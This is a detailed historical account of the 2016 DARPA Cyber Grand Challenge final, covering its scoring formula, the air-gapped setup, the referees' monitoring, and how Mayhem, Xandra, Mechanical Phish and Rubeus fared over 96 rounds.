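# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event, Las Vegas, 4 August 2016

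## What the seven machines had to do and how they were scored

The Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event was a hacking contest between seven computer programs. The US military research agency DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency) held it in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, the opening day of the hacker conference DEF CON. Over 96 rounds, the programs broke into copies of one another's software and repaired their own without human help. The prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

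The machines played capture the flag, a game in which human security experts compete against each other. Every team gets a server running the same unfamiliar software, which the organisers have written with flaws in it. A team that finds a flaw can repair its own copy and use the flaw to break into any rival's copy that still has it. A successful break-in "captures a flag", traditionally a piece of secret data on the rival's server. To keep teams from protecting their software by switching it off, the organisers also send it ordinary requests and deduct points from any team whose copy stops answering.

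DARPA wanted machines to compete because people did the same work slowly. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) describe manual code analysis as "an artisan process" that could take skilled analysts weeks or months for a single problem. Intrusion detectors and vulnerability scanners were little help with a new flaw, since they recognised only what a human analyst had already described. When DARPA (2013) announced the contest, its programme manager, Mike Walker, hoped to cut the time needed to patch a newly discovered flaw from days to seconds. Walker's model was computer chess. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, he recalled the all-machine chess tournament that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held in 1970, long before any program could challenge a grandmaster, and spoke of giving the hacking machines "a league of their own" in the same way.

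DARPA called each entrant a cyber reasoning system, meaning a program that finds software flaws, proves they exist and repairs them without human help. According to DARPA (2015), 104 teams registered in 2014, and 28 of them got through two dry runs to a qualifying event in June 2015. There the machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, whereas a typical contest for humans sets about ten programs over 48 hours. Together the entrants repaired all 590 flaws the organisers knew of. Seven teams went on to the final, and each received $750,000 to prepare. Three of them had held DARPA contracts from the start, and the other four had entered at their own expense.

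| System | Team | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Pittsburgh company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers |
| Xandra | TECHx | The company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | University of California, Santa Barbara |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | The defence contractor Raytheon |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | University of California, Berkeley; Syracuse University; the startup Cyberhaven |
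| Jima | CSDS | University of Idaho (a team of two) |
| Crspy | disekt | University of Georgia |

Each system ran on a DARPA-built computer, which had about 1,000 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory according to Pellerin (2016). An air gap separated all seven from outside networks.

### One round, step by step

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) set a minimum of 240 seconds of play per round, followed by an unscored break of at least 30 seconds. Rounds ran longer in practice. The start and end times in Lunge Technology's event archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, are nine hours and twelve minutes apart, or an average of about five and three-quarter minutes a round.

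In each round, every system had to keep a set of small flawed programs, called services, running on its server. The final used 82 services, all written for the event, and every system received the same ones at the same time. The rules allowed up to 30 at once, but the score files examined in *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) show 15 in most rounds. A service was due to stay for at least ten rounds, was removed without advance notice, and never returned. The systems received each service only as compiled processor instructions, without the source code. Each service also used a network protocol found nowhere else, so a system had to work out from the instructions alone what the program did and what input it expected.

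The machines next had to find flaws in the programs. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how Mechanical Phish did this by combining two established techniques. Fuzzing runs a program repeatedly on mutated inputs and watches for crashes. It can handle fairly large programs but gets stuck where the code requires a specific input, such as a password or a checksum. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for the values that would lead down a given path. It can get past a password check, but the work becomes unmanageable as programs get bigger. Mechanical Phish therefore fuzzed a program until it got stuck, then used symbolic execution to find an input that went further. Its makers needed an input that triggered the flaw, so they saw little use for static analysis, which inspects code without running it and does not produce such an input.

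After finding a flaw, a system could write an attack, a patch or both, but it had to submit them to DARPA's referee software at the centre of the network, which ran the attacks and installed the patches. LegitBS (2016), the group that organised DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest for humans, called this larger role for the scoring system one of the big departures from the usual game. This arrangement gave DARPA control over when attacks ran and how often. A system could aim a different attack at each rival and try up to ten times per round against each rival's copy of a service.

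Attacks took effect sooner than patches. If a service first appeared in round 20, a system that found a flaw immediately could submit an attack in that round, and the referees would run it in round 21. A patch submitted in round 20 or 21 took the service out of play in round 22 and went live in round 23. A fast attacker therefore had one round, the 21st, in which no rival could have a patch in place. Later in a service's life the delay was slightly shorter. A patch submitted in one round took the service down in the next and went live in the one after.

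During the round of downtime, every rival could download the patch and study it. DARPA called this consensus evaluation and justified it by Shannon's maxim, that a defence should hold up even when the enemy knows how it works. A patch that only rearranged memory to make existing attacks miss was no use against a rival who could read it. The rule mattered less than the designers had expected. A patch could carry code meant to crash or clog the tools of anyone who analysed it, and Team Shellphish did not dare to run their heavier analysis on rivals' patches at all. After the event, the organisers could not find a case of one system exploiting a flaw that another had accidentally introduced while patching.

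While the attacks ran, the referees also sent each service legitimate requests, called polls, to check that it still worked. Attacks and polls arrived mixed together with their senders hidden, so a system could not protect itself by blocking a rival's address. It could install filters that inspected incoming traffic, but these slowed the service by an amount that nobody could measure beforehand, and only two teams used them. At the end of the round, each system received data showing which of its attacks had worked, how its services had performed and what every competitor had scored.

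### An operating system with seven commands

The services ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA built on Linux for the contest. Programs use system calls to have the operating system do what they cannot do alone, such as opening a file or sending data. DECREE had seven system calls, compared with several hundred in ordinary Linux. They let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and get random numbers. DECREE had no files, so nothing a program did in one connection could affect the next.

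A tool that reasons about a program has to model every system call the program might make, and DECREE had only seven, so a small team could model them all. A system could also reproduce a crash to study it, because a DECREE program given the same starting conditions and input executes the same instructions and touches the same memory every time (LegitBS, *What is DECREE?*, 2016). Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE was the biggest single reason the contest was possible with the technology of the day. DECREE was also a safety measure, since its programs were incompatible with all other software and an attack written for one could not be used directly against an ordinary computer.

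The simplification left the flaws realistic. Most were memory errors long familiar in C programs, in which a program reads or writes beyond the space set aside for its data. An outsider can then make the program misbehave by sending it the right input, and the referees accepted two ways of proving this. The first was to crash a rival's service and leave values in the processor that the referees had specified in advance, which represented taking over the machine. An accidental crash did not count. The second was to extract a few bytes from a protected region of memory whose contents changed every time the program started, which represented stealing a secret.

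### The formula

For each service in each round, a system earned

**100 × availability × security × evaluation**

and its final total was the sum over all services and all rounds. DARPA's FAQ gives the product without the 100, which the game's interface then applied.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores. The first was based on the share of polls the service still answered correctly. The second was based on how much a patch had increased running time, memory use or file size, counting only whichever had worsened most. The first 5% of extra time or memory carried no penalty, nor did the first 20% of extra file size. Beyond those allowances, the score fell more than proportionally. The scoring's designers, Price, Zhivich and colleagues, explain in *House Rules* (2018) that they based the 5% on what the software industry then asked of security measures it could readily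 adopt. They also hoped a tight limit would favour patches that corrected the flaw over general-purpose defences, which tend to use more time and memory. DARPA did not publish the curve beyond the free allowance, so teams had to infer it from practice matches of about half an hour against a "sparring partner" that connected at unannounced times.

The Security score was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if any did. The Evaluation score, which rewarded attacks, was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies of that service the system had broken into, so breaking into all six gave 2.

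If a machine's patch slows a service slightly, availability might be 0.98. If no rival breaks into that service and the machine breaks into three of its six rivals' copies, it scores 0.98 × 2 × 1.5 × 100 = 294 points for the round, out of a possible 400. A machine that leaves the service unchanged and never attacks scores 200 if no rival breaks in and 100 if any does.

Attacks hurt the victim more than they helped the attacker. If a team's own service was unbroken and in perfect health, each rival it successfully attacked added a sixth of 200, or about 33 points. The first successful attack on a rival in a round halved that rival's score for the service, which removed 100 points from a service in perfect health even if the rival was earning nothing from attacks. The victim's loss therefore made up three-quarters of the 133-point change in the gap between the two teams. Another attacker in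 the same round also gained 33 points, but the victim lost no more.

Patching a service took it down for a round, in which it scored zero, so patching an unbroken service lost 200 points at once. The patch then saved 100 points in every later round in which an attack would otherwise have succeeded. After *k* such rounds the net gain was 100*k* − 200 points, so the patch broke even after two rounds and came out ahead after three. If a rival was already breaking the service in every round, the downtime lost only 100 points and the patch broke even after one round. A patch that reduced availability saved fewer points. At an availability of 0.98, it saved 96 points in an attacked round and lost 4 in a quiet one. At 0.5, it saved nothing even under constant attack, because 0.5 × 2 gives the same score as an unpatched, broken service. Since the systems had no information about when a service would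 leave the game, a patch installed late might not have enough rounds left to make up the lost points.

The designers multiplied the three factors instead of adding them to signal that every part of the task mattered equally and that excelling at one would not be enough to win. With addition, a program that did nothing could have earned full marks for security, but multiplying by its availability of zero would make its score zero. In the final, however, the factors did not carry equal weight, because availability could reduce a score to zero, while security and evaluation could each at most halve or double it.

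### What changed after the qualifier

The 2015 qualifier multiplied the same terms but scored security more harshly. Each program's developers supplied attacks against the flaws they had planted, and an entrant whose version stopped none of them scored zero for that program. Returning the original unpatched therefore earned nothing, however good the entrant's own attacks were. The final dropped the developers' attacks, so only a successful attack by a rival could lower the security score.

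Price and colleagues compare the two sets of rules by working out what four simple strategies would earn. Their sums for the final assume a single opponent that does nothing, and perfect availability throughout. On the final's scale, where 400 is the maximum, the results are:

| Strategy | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and attack | 400 | 400 |
| Patch only | 200 | 200 |
| Attack only | 0 | 400 |
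| Neither | 0 | 200 |

Machines no longer had to patch to score, and patching was worthwhile only as protection against rivals able to attack. The change mattered so much that, by fuzyll's estimate, an entry that did nothing would have finished third against the seven competitors.

Other rules were stricter in the final than in the qualifier. The qualifier had allowed 10% extra time and memory and 40% extra file size without penalty. Almost any crash caused by corrupted memory had counted as proof of a flaw, and one such proof doubled the score for that program. In the final, the same doubling required success against all six rivals.

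In the 2015 qualifier, the designers relied on the authors' attacks because they came from a neutral source. The event was online and open to a large field, so a dishonest team might have registered fake competitors and had them submit attacks that it alone knew how to block. The designers dropped the authors' attacks for the 2016 final because they expected patches to keep changing as rivals found ways through them, and an attack written for the original program would probably stop working after the first patch. That is a fair objection for patched services, but it is weaker for unpatched ones, on which the attacks would have kept working round after round. Price and colleagues themselves concede that keeping the attacks might have given the teams more reason to defend.

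## Isolating the machines and showing the contest to an audience

The scores would mean little if people helped the machines, but DARPA took some time to decide how much help to rule out. In September 2015, it asked for public comment on whether teams should be able to debug their systems during the final. Under one proposal, a team could stop for repairs at any time but would earn nothing more from any service its system had already received. Another allowed repairs in scheduled breaks, with fresh services after each one. A third gave teams some time at the start to check that everything worked. In May 2016, DARPA ruled that the machines would play every round without human help. At least one team was already preparing its system for a day without repairs by using a "chaos monkey", a program that corrupts memory and shuts down computers at random.

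### Cutting the machines off

The teams had been working on their machines remotely. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) scheduled a shutdown to start on 28 July, during which the organisers would move the computers onto a stage in the Paris hotel ballroom. DARPA hoped to restore remote access on 1 August but warned that the move might make this impossible, so each team had to leave its system ready to start up and compete unattended. Any remaining access would end at 3 pm Las Vegas time on 3 August. The organisers would then remove the cabling used for it and begin certifying the air gap.

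DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), which the referees kept, records that the deputy director of the DARPA office running the contest cut the cable on 3 August, but the time is doubtful. The entry is stamped 18:45 UTC, or 11:45 am in Las Vegas, more than three hours before the deadline. A later entry mentions a computer fault at 2:30 pm, "prior to airgap". The log mixes three time zones. If a referee mislabelled Eastern time as UTC, the deputy director cut the cable at 3:45 pm Las Vegas time, which fits both the deadline and the fault report.

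DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) required officials to remove every wireless device from inside the air gap and disconnect every communications cable that crossed its wall before they certified the gap. After that, no cables or digital media could enter. The finalists' instructions allowed only the referees and Walker inside. The event plan also allowed DARPA-appointed officials, and required a security sweep before entry. Referees could not bring phones in and had separate computers inside for their analysis.

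The teams could also hand in sealed discs for reinstalling their systems after a catastrophic hardware failure. The referees would do this without any help from the team. Four teams handed in discs. TECHx and CodeJitsu supplied one CD each, Shellphish two, and ForAllSecure a Blu-ray disc. A referee logged the discs' arrival inside at 5:37 pm on 3 August. The log has no time for the certification, so the discs may have been an exception to the ban on incoming media. It also has no entry for anyone using them.

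DARPA reserved the right to start several games after the disconnection and told the teams that their systems would not be notified which one was the final. Each system therefore had to treat every game as the final. On 3 August, however, Walker and four colleagues agreed unanimously to hold no additional practice, so the final was probably the only game the isolated machines played.

DARPA also had to show that it had not rigged the game. The polls and the secret memory contents depended on random numbers, which anyone who knew the starting value, or seed, could predict. DARPA therefore asked each team for a phrase (Shellphish sent "Shell we play a game?") and added one of its own. It converted the eight phrases into numbers with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that is impractical to reverse, and combined the results to make the seed. DARPA had published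 a hashed commitment to its own phrase on 10 June, a week before the teams' deadline. This prevented DARPA from changing its phrase to suit the teams' phrases, while keeping it secret so that they could not tailor theirs to it. Hashes of the scoring formula and the schedule of services likewise committed DARPA to both, since any later change would have produced a different hash.

Everyone who had built, hosted, refereed or managed the contest was also to sign a certificate of autonomous operation during the event, and competitors could add their names. There is no mention of a signing in the log or in DARPA's announcements of the results.

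### The stage and the disc robot

The stage stood off the floor so that nobody could run a hidden network cable up into a machine, two of the organisers explained in a talk (Thompson and Vidas (2018), in *CGC Monitor*). At least part of the wall around it was glass. The electricians, from an events technology firm, normally hide their cabling, but the organisers had them leave all of it in view. Only power cables and cooling water connected the machines to the outside, according to Computerworld.

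Advanced HPC, which supplied the computers, built eight racks, including one spare. Each rack weighed about a ton and held 64 computers, or nodes, each with two processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. A rack could draw up to 22 kilowatts, and the whole installation needed 250 kilowatts, more than the hotel could supply.

Seven machines competed, but the Department of Defense's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity* (2016) reports 15 supercomputers on the stage. That figure probably includes the contest's own equipment. Each team had a dedicated set of referee computers that ran its services, sent the polls and launched rivals' attacks. Seven of these sets plus Advanced HPC's eight racks would make 15, although the article does not break the number down.

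Air cooling could not cope with the heat, so DARPA put together a liquid-cooled data centre in 29 hours, as DatacenterDynamics' *DARPA builds pop up liquid cooled data center in 29 hours* reported. The stage stood above 180 tons of water. One of the two water pumps failed at 2:31 pm on the day, although Advanced HPC later wrote that the competition had gone off "without a hitch". Investigating would have meant shutting everything down, so the referees carried on with the other pump.

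Computers inside the air gap recorded data for the show on discs, which a robot moved to a reader on the outside. The discs travelled only outwards, so nobody could use them to send instructions back. Communications of the ACM describes them as Blu-ray discs and Advanced HPC as CDs. Thompson and Vidas mention only "optical media", and the type is not clear from the log either.

The organisers also had a spare robot, but it failed at 8:16 am, three-quarters of an hour before play began, and they gave up repairing it at 8:33. Data also left by USB drive, although Communications of the ACM describes the robot as the only way out. The referees exported one round's data on a drive for the visualisation team at 1:36 pm, and they logged the name of the cadet who "caught" it. The event plan allowed other one-way transfers if Walker approved them.

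The referees recorded one breach of the air gap, on the evening of 5 August, a day after play ended. Somebody had placed a power distribution box just inside the wall and run its cables out between two glass panels to audiovisual equipment. Walker let the box stay on condition that the referees logged all work on it.

### Checking for attacks on the contest itself

Isolation kept outsiders away from the machines, but the machines still sent programs to DARPA's computers. The people who built the machines included some of the world's best hackers, and they could have put code in a patch or an attack to take over the referees' system and change the score. The event plan required the referees to pause play if they found such an attempt, and only Walker could let play resume.

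Michael Thompson of the Naval Postgraduate School spent most of three years on a system for detecting such attempts. It simulated the entire contest network, down to the processors, with many copies running on 32 servers. Thompson and Vidas ran the competitors' patches, attacks and traffic filters in this simulation and monitored the operating system for changes to the tables that control which memory a program may use, and for attempts to acquire an administrator's identity. They also looked for return instructions with no matching call, a sign that an attacker is stringing together fragments of existing code. The monitoring ran outside the simulated computers, so a hostile program had nothing on its own machine to find or disable.

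Each patched service was down for a round, and DARPA used that time to inspect the patch. Thompson and Vidas found no attempt to subvert the contest. They watched for abnormal behaviour rather than comparing programs with a list of known attacks, so a technique would not have escaped detection merely because it was new.

### Putting it on a screen

A software contest was harder to show to spectators than DARPA's earlier contests for self-driving cars, Walker told reporters, because everything happened "inside the logic and memory of networked computers" (Nextgov's *It’ll Be Brains vs. Bots in Vegas Cyberwar Sponsored by the Pentagon* (2016)). DARPA therefore staged the evening like a televised sports event. The doors opened at 3:30 pm, and the main show ran from 5 to 8 pm with a live webcast. The astrophysicist Hakeem Oluseyi and a hacker known as Visi provided the commentary. The Christian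 Science Monitor's *With the drama but not the bruises, hacking becomes a spectator sport* lists a third host, the hacker Hawaii John. A reporter interviewed the teams, who sat on leather couches near the stage.

The size of the audience is uncertain. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) gives 5,000, which is also the capacity DARPA had advertised for the hall. Szoldra, in *A team of hackers won $2 million by building a machine*, wrote of "hundreds". Computerworld's reporter put the crowd in the thousands, which is probably the most precise estimate the evidence supports.

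The event programme, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, explains what the screens showed. In the main view, each machine had a card covered in hexagonal tiles, one for each service. Polls flew towards the cards as white spheres that turned green if the service answered correctly and red if it did not. Attacks appeared as cones in the attacker's colour. Another view drew each score as a box with availability as its height, security as its width and evaluation as its length, so its volume was the product of the three. A machine with poor availability had a flat box, however well it attacked.

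A third view traced a program's execution from left to right, with loops in the code appearing as loops in the line. Wiens (2017), who worked on the tools behind these traces, explained in *CGC Wrapup Video* that they recorded which instruction the processor executed at each step, and that even this sequence alone produced informative shapes. The production team used a companion tool during the show "to try to make sense of the chaos". The referees also helped look for material. At 2:11 pm, one of them noticed that a program ran on the contest's machines but not on the public version of DECREE, and the visualisation team got the details "for story finding".

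### How much of it was live

Nine hours of play would not fit into a three-hour show, so DARPA planned to replay the day on a compressed time scale. The replay would catch up with the machines at the end, and the audience would see the final result as it happened. Until the doors opened, only team members could watch. The referees' log gives this sequence for 4 August, with the advertised times of the show added:

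| Time | Event | Round |
|---|---|---|
| 7:42 am | Referees plug each machine back into the contest network | – |
| 9:00 am | Play begins | 0 |
| 12:41 pm | Play passes the minimum of 40 scored rounds for a valid contest | 40 |
| 3:16 pm | Referees log ForAllSecure's complaint that Mayhem's attacks are missing | 67 |
| 3:30 pm | Doors open to the public | About 70 |
| 3:33–3:54 pm | Referees pause play to investigate | 71 |
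| 5:00 pm | Main show begins | About 83 |
| 5:10 pm | Referees log the teams' vote against letting Mayhem reboot | 85 |
| 6:13 pm | Play ends | 95 |
| 8:00 pm | Main show is due to end | – |

Most of the contest was over before the public came in. When the commentators began at 5 pm, only about 13 of the 96 rounds remained. ForAllSecure's Alex Rebert told Szoldra that the team had noticed Mayhem's trouble at 2 or 3 pm, so the day's most important failure also came before the doors opened.

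Play ended while the audience was in the hall, but an hour and 47 minutes before the show was due to finish at 8 pm. The audience therefore almost certainly watched the last rounds as a replay. A live finish had been planned, but it was unlikely from the start because the event plan stopped play by about 7 pm at the latest. Communications of the ACM gives 8 pm as the end of the game, apparently a confusion with the end of the show.

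The same confusion probably explains some of the conflicting reports of how long the contest lasted. DARPA's announcement on the night gave "almost 10 hours", and DARPA (2016) changed this to "more than eight hours" the next day. DARPA's programme page and Advanced HPC both give nearly twelve hours. The public archive's figure of nine hours and twelve minutes matches the log. The time from the start of play to the end of the show was eleven hours, and the total approaches twelve only if the last hour of preparation is included.

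The figure "more than eight hours" may come from the planned length of a round. With 270 seconds of play and the minimum 30-second break, 96 rounds would take exactly eight hours. The contest ran 72 minutes longer. A delay in round 1 and the pauses in rounds 71 and 75 account for about 29 of those minutes, and the other 43 average about 27 extra seconds per round.

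## How the scores moved over 96 rounds

The published score files have one folder for each of the 96 rounds, numbered 0 to 95. Team Shellphish gave the total as 95, and so did Vamosi in ForAllSecure's podcast episode *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*. They probably used the last round's number as the total, which leaves out round 0.

All seven systems scored 2,000 in round 0, when ten services were in play and no patches or attacks were running yet. Their scores diverged in round 2, when the first patches took services down. Mechanical Phish, which tried to patch everything it received, scored 850 in that round and was last after round 5. It then scored between 2,979 and 2,992 in every round from 6 to 16. Rubeus led after five of the six rounds from 1 to 6. Mayhem passed it in round 7 and stayed in front for the rest of the contest.

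These are the running totals of the four systems that finished highest:

| After round | Mayhem | Xandra | Mechanical Phish | Rubeus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75,497 | 70,047 | 68,496 | 69,072 |
| 39 | 116,327 | 107,324 | 107,069 | 100,030 |
| 42 | 125,024 | 115,816 | 110,877 | 108,499 |
| 64 | 186,883 | 177,273 | 171,804 | 171,079 |
| 83 | 239,742 | 229,538 | 223,015 | 221,298 |
| 95 | 270,042 | 262,036 | 254,452 | 251,759 |

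### Mayhem's lead and its breakdown

With 15 services in play, a system that made no attacks and suffered none earned at most 3,000 points a round. Mayhem scored more than that in 14 of the 16 rounds from 7 to 22, so its attacks were earning points. By Team Shellphish's count, Mayhem broke into ten services in the first 49 rounds, and Mechanical Phish, the next best, broke into six.

Mayhem also patched sparingly, changing only ten services all day. Its co-creator Brumley (2018) explained in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a patch adding 5% overhead to a program could be worse than leaving the flaw unpatched, unless somebody was attacking the program. Mayhem therefore looked for signs of an attack. For example, if it found a flaw within seconds, it treated the flaw as one its rivals would also find.

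Mayhem's lead over Xandra grew from 4,345 points after round 22 to 9,003 after round 39, more because Xandra scored poorly than because of Mayhem's attacks. Xandra averaged 2,645 points a round from round 23 to round 39.

Mayhem then stopped attacking and sent no traffic at all. Its makers noticed because it normally sent something to every rival in every round. When it had no working attack, it sent a decoy meant to make the rival waste time or patch a service unnecessarily.

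DARPA's event log shows that Mayhem's attacks were reaching the referees' computers, which rejected them because they were for services no longer in the game. The referees checked the last 300 rejected attacks and found none aimed at a current service. One attack sent in round 68 was for a service that had left in round 51, so Mayhem was at least 17 rounds behind. Services were guaranteed to stay in the game for only ten rounds, so a machine that far behind would miss most of them.

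They also checked whether the fault was their own. They compared the data files Mayhem had received for rounds 52 to 55 with Galactica's and found them identical. They also sent a fake attack through Mayhem's connection, with a valid service number but an impossible target and number of attempts. The interface reported errors only for the target and the number of attempts, so its list of services was up to date. Mayhem's hardware was also working normally.

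Walker later explained that the recovery rules covered only failures caused by the hardware or the contest's own systems. In round 81 he still offered to allow a reboot if every team agreed. The teams voted it down, though one of Mayhem's makers remembered only a flat refusal.

Mayhem's makers never established the cause. They told Vamosi that Mayhem seemed to receive data faster than it could process it, so a backlog kept growing. A failing disk in the main database computer might have slowed it down. They had kept few logs because they saw little use for them in a contest that would happen only once, and they had never run Mayhem for so long before. The last sign in the event log that Mayhem was working is an attack that the interface accepted in round 95, but there was no round 96 in which to run it. According to a team member, the service it targeted had stayed in the game long enough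 for the attack to be valid.

Accounts differ on when Mayhem broke down, partly because they describe different stages of the breakdown. Tyler Nighswander of the Mayhem team, in a mailing-list message of August 2017, thought it began around round 30. Team Shellphish wrote that Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49, and Computerworld reported that the system was disabled for most of the final 30 rounds.

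The scores suggest an early date. After round 22, Mayhem never scored more than 3,000 points in a round. From round 38 onwards, its scores were all multiples of 100 or at most 22 points below one, the pattern expected of a machine earning nothing from attacks. Its last flags may have come from attacks it had submitted much earlier, since an accepted attack seems to have kept running until its owner replaced it.

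### Why the breakdown cost so little

Mayhem was 9,544 points ahead of Xandra after round 49. Mayhem's lead grew to a peak of 10,204 over the next 34 rounds, even without its attacks. Xandra narrowed the gap only in the last 12 rounds and finished 8,006 points behind. At that pace, it would have needed about 44 more rounds to catch up.

This was because most services were safe without any defence. From round 49 to the end, Mayhem had 695 chances to score, counting each service in each round as one. Judging by Team Shellphish's figures, rivals broke in on 106 of those occasions. A machine that did nothing would have earned 200 points for each occasion without a break-in and 100 for each with one. That comes to 128,400 points, slightly more than the 127,828 Mayhem earned.

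The other systems gained points from attacks, but they lost a round's points on a service whenever they patched it, and some of their patches ran slowly. Only Xandra outscored Mayhem from round 50 onwards, by 126,566 points to 125,028. Xandra ranked first of the seven systems for security and second for availability (Nguyen-Tuong, 2018, *Xandra*).

Rebert, the Mayhem team's captain, saw another benefit in the breakdown. Rivals could no longer observe and learn from Mayhem's attacks, which may have kept the number of attacks in circulation low. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

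Mayhem may not have been completely idle. Rebert told the audience that it had stopped submitting attacks and patches, but the referees saw it upload valid patches in round 86. Its scores in the following rounds show no obvious loss from downtime, so it is unclear whether those patches had any effect.

### Rubeus and Mechanical Phish fight for third

Rubeus was second for most of the first 22 rounds and was still 576 points ahead of Mechanical Phish after round 25. It then scored 1,687, 744, 1,002 and 1,353 in rounds 26 to 29. The 744 was the lowest score by any system in any round. Mechanical Phish overtook Rubeus in round 26 and was 7,483 points ahead after round 35.

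Computerworld blamed a patch that apparently used so much processor time that it slowed Rubeus's other services until Rubeus removed it. TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* also attributed the fall to a damaging patch. The archive is consistent with this account and adds downtime as a second cause. Rubeus replaced seven of its 15 services at once in round 29, according to Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*. The other eight could earn at most 1,600 points in total without attacks, so Rubeus lost about half its potential score that round to downtime alone, probably while undoing the earlier damage.

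Traffic filters may have contributed to the overload. Lunge Technology records that Rubeus changed two sets of filters in round 24 and five in round 29. Team Shellphish found that a filter protecting one service could slow down others, and Rubeus's makers told the team that they had had the same problem. The filters and the patch were both Rubeus's own defences, but the archive does not show how much each contributed to the slowdown.

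Mechanical Phish had a similar collapse 13 rounds later. After round 35 it was well ahead of Rubeus and seven points ahead of Xandra, in second place. Its policy was to patch each service once, usually in the service's second round. If it had an attack ready, it waited a round so that the attack could run first. If a patched service's performance then fell below a set threshold, it restored the original program and never patched that service again.

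In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched a service catalogued as NRFIN_00066. Over the next two rounds, the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply, and it scored 1,048 and 1,160. In response, it withdrew its patches, including the sound ones. Lunge Technology lists seven services that Mechanical Phish replaced in round 42. Mechanical Phish's score of 1,600 is exactly 200 points for each of the remaining eight.

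Lunge Technology's *Challenge Information* records the history of one of the seven, a mail server. From round 36 to round 41, the archive marks rivals' failed attacks on Mechanical Phish's copy as having met defences. The mark disappears in round 42, which supports Team Shellphish's account that their system went back to the original versions.

Shellphish considered the episode a scoring fault, because one service's measured performance depended on another service. Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring, called it a "self-inflicted denial-of-service problem". They describe an unnamed "Team B", apparently Shellphish, whose system wrongly withdrew patches because an unrelated service was using too much of the shared processor.

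Both descriptions fit the same mechanism. All of a team's services ran on one computer, so a program that used too many resources could slow the others. The organisers have a good case that Mechanical Phish caused a real slowdown. Team Shellphish also have a point, because the feedback measured each service separately and didn't show which one was causing the problem. A machine that relied on that feedback would remove good patches along with the bad one.

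One team exploited the shared processor in its attacks. After capturing a flag, its attack program put the victim's service into an endless loop, which took processor time from the victim's other services. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this lowered anyone's score.

From round 40 to round 42, Mechanical Phish scored 4,661 points fewer than Rubeus. Rubeus had scored 6,093 fewer than Mechanical Phish in its own four bad rounds, so Mechanical Phish was still ahead, but only by 2,378. Mechanical Phish kept patching, and a timing fault sometimes made it submit several different patches for the same service, each of which took the service down for another round. By the end of round 64, its lead had shrunk to 725 points.

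Attacks helped Mechanical Phish pull away from Rubeus again. After the first 49 rounds, it broke into nine more services and captured 196 more flags, while Rubeus broke into three more services and captured 111 more flags. Mechanical Phish finished 2,693 points ahead of Rubeus.

### The flat middle of the game

In round 45, all seven systems scored between 2,785 and 2,933 out of a possible 6,000. A system that attacked nobody and had one of its 15 services compromised earned 2,900, and most systems stayed close to that score for long stretches. Attacks succeeded on seven of the 15 services in round 23, the busiest round, and on none in rounds 38 and 39.

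Over the whole contest, the machines broke into 20 of the 82 services. Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, gave these figures in a message reproduced in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017). In at least five of the 20, the machines exploited flaws that the services' authors had not intended. Xandra found one such flaw, according to TechBeacon.

Most of the flaws the machines found were stack overflows. The stack is the memory where a program keeps temporary data and the address to return to after finishing a task. Input that overruns its space on the stack can overwrite that address and redirect the program. Eagle counted only one genuine success against the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs. Heap attacks were harder because every service managed its heap with custom code that was new to the machines.

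Finding a flaw was often easier than exploiting it. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 services but produced working attacks for only 15. Its makers traced part of the shortfall to a stray line of code that stopped one of its tools from working on any service made up of several programs. They suspected that scheduling faults caused the rest but could not identify them. Nighswander suggested, half in jest, that so few services were exploited because Mayhem was broken. Mayhem had exploited ten in the first 49 rounds, so its absence probably mattered, though how many others it would have exploited is unknown.

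The rules did not penalise failed attacks, so a few systems sent generic ones, unlikely to work, whenever they had nothing better. One system guessed at the contents of the secret memory and was right once, but at least twice it replaced a working attack with a guess and stopped scoring. Another team planted a fake flaw in most of its patches. The flaw was easy to find with common analysis tools but could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

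The machines also seemed to respond to each other quickly. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Wiens, 2017) describes an exchange that took several rounds. One system overflowed a rival's stack and ran code it had placed there, disguising the address of the secret memory it was reading. As soon as the rules allowed, the defender submitted a patch that prevented code on the stack from running. The attacker then rebuilt its attack from fragments of the service's existing code, but this exposed the address in the network traffic. The defender blocked the new attack with a filter that looked for the first bytes of the address. Wiens cautioned that nobody watching knew whether the systems were reacting to each other or working through prepared options that happened to fit.

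### The Sendmail flaw

Six of the services were "rematches", modelled on famous flaws in real software. The one that attracted the most attention copied a mistake in crackaddr, a function that processes addresses in the email server Sendmail. A commentator on the broadcast called it "the Everest of program analysis", as Communications of the ACM reported.

The function copies an address into a fixed amount of memory. It keeps a marker near the end of that space to leave room for closing any open brackets. The marker should move back when a bracket opens and forward when it closes. In one case the program doesn't move it back, so each pair of brackets pushes the marker further forward. After enough pairs, the marker is past the end of the space, and the rest of the address overwrites the stack.

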